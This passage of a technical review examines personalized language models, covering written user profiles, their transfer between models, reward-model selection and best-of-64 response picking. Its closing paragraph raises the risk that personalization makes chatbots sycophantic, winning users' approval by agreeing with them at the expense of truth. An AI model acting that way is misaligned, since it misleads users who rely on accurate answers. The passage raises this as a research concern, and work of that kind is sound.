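However, people also object to some accurate inferences. In the study, 22 inferences were inaccurate and uncomfortable, but another 15 were accurate and uncomfortable, including some about gender identity or unpublished research. People were also less comfortable with surprising inferences. The 82 inferences they found least surprising and least intrusive averaged 4.8 out of 5 for comfort, while the 23 that were both surprising and intrusive averaged 1.7. If users delete whatever makes them uncomfortable, the remaining statements will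 tend to be unsurprising, and the profile will drift toward the kind of description Forer gave his students.

Monteiro and colleagues found that participants wanted to correct an unwelcome inference if it was wrong, and to restrict who could use it if it was right. A single delete button doesn't distinguish between these two requests. If a user deletes the inference that they like flattering answers, a method that treats every deletion as a correction would conclude that they don't like them, even if they do and only disliked reading about it.

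## Does a profile carry over to other models and lead to better responses?

A user embedding works only with the reward model it was trained with, so a company that replaces the model has to compute every user's embedding again. A written profile can go into the prompt of any language model, whether that model scores responses or writes them, and even if its weights are private. But adding the profile doesn't guarantee that the model will predict the user's choices more accurately or write better responses.

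### One model writes, another judges

Ryan and colleagues had several models build SynthesizeMe prompts for PRISM users, then tested each model's prompts with the other models as judges. Accuracy depended mainly on the size of the judge. GPT-4o-mini was the best judge, and it benefited even from prompts built by the small Llama 3.2 3B. Among models larger than 3B, prompts generally transferred well. A company could therefore use a large model once per user to build the prompt and a cheaper model as the judge, or build the prompts with a cheap model and spend more on the judge.

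But these prompts contain examples of the user's choices as well as a profile, and an example is the same text whichever model selected it. The 3B model wrote poor profiles, so GPT-4o-mini may have benefited mostly from the examples. Checking this would require a grid of results for profiles alone.

Nam and colleagues gave GPT-4 models PLUS profiles that contained no examples, so the experiment tested the written text itself. The profiles helped GPT-4o predict new PRISM users' choices but did not help the stronger GPT-4.1.

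### Training a writer for many readers

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, trained a model specifically to write portable profiles. Their AlignXplore+ starts from Qwen3-8B and first learns by imitation. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, produces the profiles to imitate:

1. It reads a user's earlier choices and one later pair, without being told which option the user picked, and writes a profile relevant to that pair.
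2. It predicts the later choice from the profile. If the prediction is wrong, the profile is out.
3. It merges the surviving profiles, of which there must be at least three, into one. The merged profile has to predict at least 80% of the later choices.

The procedure produced 541,000 training examples from book purchases on Amazon, clicks on news articles (the MIND data set) and choices between responses (AlignX). The merging is meant to prevent profiles that focus too narrowly on one aspect of a person. But the later choices include only those that a small trained model already predicts with at least 90% confidence, so the procedure, like SynthesizeMe, discards many of the surprising choices that could reveal the most about someone.

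Reinforcement learning follows. AlignXplore+ writes four profiles from the early part of a history, picks one at random and writes four updated versions using later choices. The immediate reward r(P) is the probability that another language model, given profile P, assigns to the user's actual next choice. A first profile also earns credit for what the updates achieve:

R(P) = r(P) + γ × (average reward of the four updates)

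where γ sets the weight of future usefulness. As printed, this formula gives all four first profiles the same bonus. The next step subtracts the group's average, which would cancel it. The actual code presumably treats the updated profile differently, since removing the bonus lowered accuracy after an update by 0.5 to 2.6 points.

The table compares AlignXplore+ with the untrained Qwen3-8B as profile writers to show whether the benefit of training depends on the reader. It gives the percentage points that training added with each of three readers. "Familiar" data sets are those used in training.

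| Model that reads the profile | Familiar, items | Familiar, responses | New, items | New, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.5 | +12.3 | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +3.0 | +13.4 | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +3.8 | +17.7 | +2.5 | +2.1 |

The gains carried over to both of the other models that read the profiles, and GPT-OSS-20B gained the most. This is good evidence that the profiles are not written in a code that only the original model can interpret. The gains carried over much less well to new data. On response choices from new data sets, the two other models did 1.8 and 3.0 points better with profiles from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model without this training, than with profiles from the trained model.

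### What the summary leaves out

Using a portable profile instead of the raw history can reduce accuracy, because a list of films someone has liked contains a lot of information that a paragraph about their taste can't. Qwen3-8B picked the right film 88.6% of the time from a user's full history and 75.8% from an AlignXplore+ profile.

Liu and colleagues report that profiles average 75.1 across nine scores, against 70.5 for TALLRec, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict choices directly from raw histories. Three of those scores come from a single data set, P-Soups, on which TALLRec does badly. Without them, TALLRec leads by 75.5 to 71.5. The profile writer also reasoned at length before writing, while the untrained model that received raw histories answered immediately, so some of the profiles' advantage on P-Soups may come from the extra reasoning.

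Profiles also got worse when the histories contained only what users had chosen. On new response data, AlignXplore+ fell from 76.2% to 65.3%. PLUS lost only about a point from the same change on UltraFeedback-P2, where users' preferences are much simpler.

AlignXplore+ can update a profile without rereading the old choices. It writes a new profile from the existing one and the new choices. Liu and colleagues tested this by splitting each history in half, so each profile went through one update. The average score was 73.2, compared with 75.1 when the model read everything at once. For preferences about style, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.3%. A real assistant might update a profile hundreds of times, and errors could build up in ways that a test of one update can't show.

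### From one task to another

A profile inferred from someone's news clicks might help a chatbot answer that person's questions. Liu and colleagues tried this in both directions:

| Profile writer | From responses to news | From news to responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 50.4% |
| AlignXplore+ | 74.9% | 51.1% |

News clicks did not help predict which response a person would prefer. Predicting news clicks from response preferences scored 74.9%, but the profiles and the choices belonged to different people because no user appears in both data sets. The researchers matched the 1,000 most similar pairs of histories and swapped the choices to be predicted. The paper's main text describes the aim as carrying over the *same* user's preferences, which this design can't test.

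When AlignXplore+ read a person's own news history, accuracy on MIND was 71.4%, lower than with a stranger's profile from another task. The test users differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the profiles may have helped for reasons that had little to do with the individual, for example by describing interests that many news readers share. Testing profiles of randomly chosen strangers would have been an easy way to check this.

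### Responses written with a profile

So far the profile has helped a model choose between finished responses. It can also go to the chatbot that writes them. Nam and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer new prompts from 308 unseen PRISM users, with and without each user's PLUS profile. The version written with the profile won 72% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 69% for GPT-4.1. (The paper gives the number of prompts as 616 in one place and 906 in another. Either is enough to rule out chance.)

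The users didn't judge these responses. A reward model did, after training on PRISM choices together with users' survey ratings of qualities such as factuality and creativity. A reward model with this input predicted only 62.3% of new users' real choices. Suppose the judge here had the same accuracy and made its mistakes at random. If the profile improved a share w of the responses, the observed win rate would be

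0.623w + 0.377(1 − w)

Even if every response improved (w = 1), this comes to only 62.3%. The observed 72% is higher, so the judge's mistakes can't have been random in this way. Perhaps the pairs were easier to judge than real ones, or the judge systematically favored something that profiles tend to bring out, such as extra detail.

GPT-4.1's results point toward the second explanation. The profiles didn't help it predict new users' choices, yet the responses it wrote with them won 69% of the time. Many PLUS profiles describe users who want detailed, balanced and factual answers, which plenty of people like. In one example, GPT-4o's default answer about abortion was a cautious paragraph, and the profile led it to add legal and medical specifics. A comparison with responses written using another user's profile would have shown how much of the win rate came from personalization.

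The profiles did change the writing in specific ways. For a user who preferred practical suggestions to long explanations, a response shrank from 166 words to 56. Other changes were clumsier. In a response about why people like cats, the model wrote that a cat's autonomy might suit the user's "appreciation for independence". Readers may find such unrequested comments on their personality more irritating than helpful.

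### Does better prediction produce better writing?

Developers usually choose a personalized reward model by its accuracy on preference pairs, but the model is meant to steer a chatbot. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that accuracy predicts how well the model steers.

They used reward-guided decoding, which avoids retraining the chatbot for each user. At every step, the method takes the chatbot's most probable next tokens (words or parts of words) and picks the one with the highest value of

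log π(token) + λ × r(token)

Here π is the chatbot's probability, r is the personalized reward and λ is its weight. The score s is the sum of these values over a whole response. *Policy accuracy* is the share of held-out pairs in which the user's chosen response has the higher s.

Even when a reward model ranks a pair correctly, the combined score can favor the rejected response. With λ = 1, this happens if the reward model scores the chosen response 3 points higher but the chatbot's log-probability favors the rejected one by 4. The reward model also has to score unfinished text, though developers usually train it on complete responses.

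On a data set of summaries with simple style preferences, one method had a reward accuracy of 77% but a policy accuracy of 50 to 55%, while the chatbot alone reached 62 to 65%. Another method, LoRE, which gives each user a mixture of shared reward functions, had a reward accuracy of 83% and a policy accuracy of 81%, so good predictions can carry over. The rank correlation between reward accuracy and policy accuracy (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1) was between 0.08 and 0.31. On PRISM it was 0.17 to 0.29. Each correlation was calculated from about eight methods, too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship.

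On PRISM, VPL had lower reward accuracy than the shared model but tied with it on policy accuracy. VPL scored 64 to 66% and the shared model 64.5%, measured on one pair for each of 139 users. Rezk and colleagues call this a complete reversal and say VPL had the best policy accuracy, but the difference is too small to support that.

Ranking finished responses doesn't test whether a profile improves what a model writes, so they built Pref-LaMP, a test based on researchers' abstracts and titles. The "chosen" title is the one the researcher wrote, and the "rejected" title belongs to a similar paper. A 7B chatbot writes its own title, and ROUGE-1 measures its word overlap with the real one. The last column shows how often each reward model scored the titles it had guided above the chatbot's unguided titles.

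| What guides the chatbot | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Wins according to its own reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 45.5 | – |
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 | 99.9% |
| Shared model, averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.9 | 84.4% |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 | 73.7% |
| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 37.6 | 48.4% |
| Random examples of the user's choices | – | 74.7% | 47.4 | – |
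| Examples similar to the new abstract | – | – | 48.9 | – |

The shared reward model and LoRE differed by 19 points in reward accuracy but produced equally good titles. The model with the highest policy accuracy in the table produced some of the worst titles. The shared model scored the responses it helped to write as better in 99.9% of cases, but the gain was only half a point. A reward model's scores are therefore weak evidence of improvement when it helped to write the responses.

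Putting examples into the prompt worked best for chatbots with 3B parameters or more. In this task, an example includes a title the user wrote, so the chatbot has a sample of the user's style to copy. By contrast, a PRISM history contains only responses that chatbots wrote. The task is also a weak test of individual taste, since a model without user information already got 85% of the pairs right. Rezk and colleagues didn't test written profiles.

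### Picking the best of 64

Developers can avoid scoring unfinished text by having the chatbot write several complete responses and using a reward model to pick one. *Personalized RewardBench* tests this approach with six ordinary reward models. A small chatbot wrote 16 answers to each question, each reward model picked one, and a language model that was given the asker's actual wishes graded the picks. The paper then compares how the six rank by these grades with how they rank by accuracy on PersonalRewardBench, the benchmark from the SynthesizeMe paper.

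The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) was 0.09 for both the Chatbot Arena and the PRISM parts. Accuracy on the researchers' own benchmark correlated somewhat better, at 0.26, or 0.37 when they used the reward models to train the chatbot instead. They call their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a chatbot, but with only six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so all of these figures are weak evidence.

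Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) directly compared personalized selectors, including SynthesizeMe, in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*. Given a summary of a user, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 64 explanations of why a product or place would suit that person, and each selector picked one. The researchers scored each pick against the user's own review-style explanation using ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap.

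| Selector | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, no profile | 0.203 | 0.168 | 0.138 |
| LLM judge with SynthesizeMe profile | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.138 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| GPO | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| Ranker by Ma and colleagues | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |

SynthesizeMe captured 1 to 2% of the possible improvement over a random pick, and the same 8B judge did no worse without a profile. The judge chose by knockout tournament, which takes six rounds for 64 responses. If it is right in 60% of comparisons, the best response has about a 5% chance (0.6^6) of winning all six rounds. At 90% accuracy, the chance would be 53%. A judge with the modest accuracy typical of PersonalRewardBench will rarely find the best response in a large pool, though it may still find an above-average one.

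This was a hard test for a written profile. Instead of asking the user to choose between each pair of machine-written explanations, the researchers marked as preferred the one that shared more wording with the user's own text, so there may have been no describable taste for the language model to find. Unlike the judge, the other selectors had trained on many users' data to predict this kind of overlap.

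When Ma and colleagues gave each user someone else's fitted parameters or examples, the trained methods' scores changed by at most 0.0008, so the better selectors did not succeed by knowing the individual either. The researchers argue that the summary in the chatbot's prompt had already personalized all 64 candidates, and the selector only had to identify which one resembled a text the user would write. If they are right, a profile may be more useful for writing responses than for choosing among them.

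Word overlap is a crude measure of that resemblance. Ma and colleagues found that the same response out of 64 scored highest on both ROUGE-L and BLEU, a similar measure, in 17 to 28% of cases on these three data sets.

### Asking the users

The studies score response quality with a reward model, a language model given a list of wishes, or a count of shared words. Ma and colleagues leave a study with human raters for future work. The most informative raters would be the profiled users. Each could blindly compare responses written with their own profile, a stranger's profile and no profile.

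A study testing whether people prefer responses based on their own profile to ones based on a stranger's wouldn't need to be enormous. If people chose the response based on their own profile 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. If they chose it 55% of the time, the study would need about 800 comparisons for the same chance.

Ratings would show whether users like the responses more, which isn't quite the same as whether the responses are better. Ryan and colleagues warn that personalization could make chatbots more sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear instead of the truth. If a profile correctly records that a user likes agreement, it would help a chatbot win comparisons by agreeing with that user. So a study should also have someone other than the user check the responses for accuracy.
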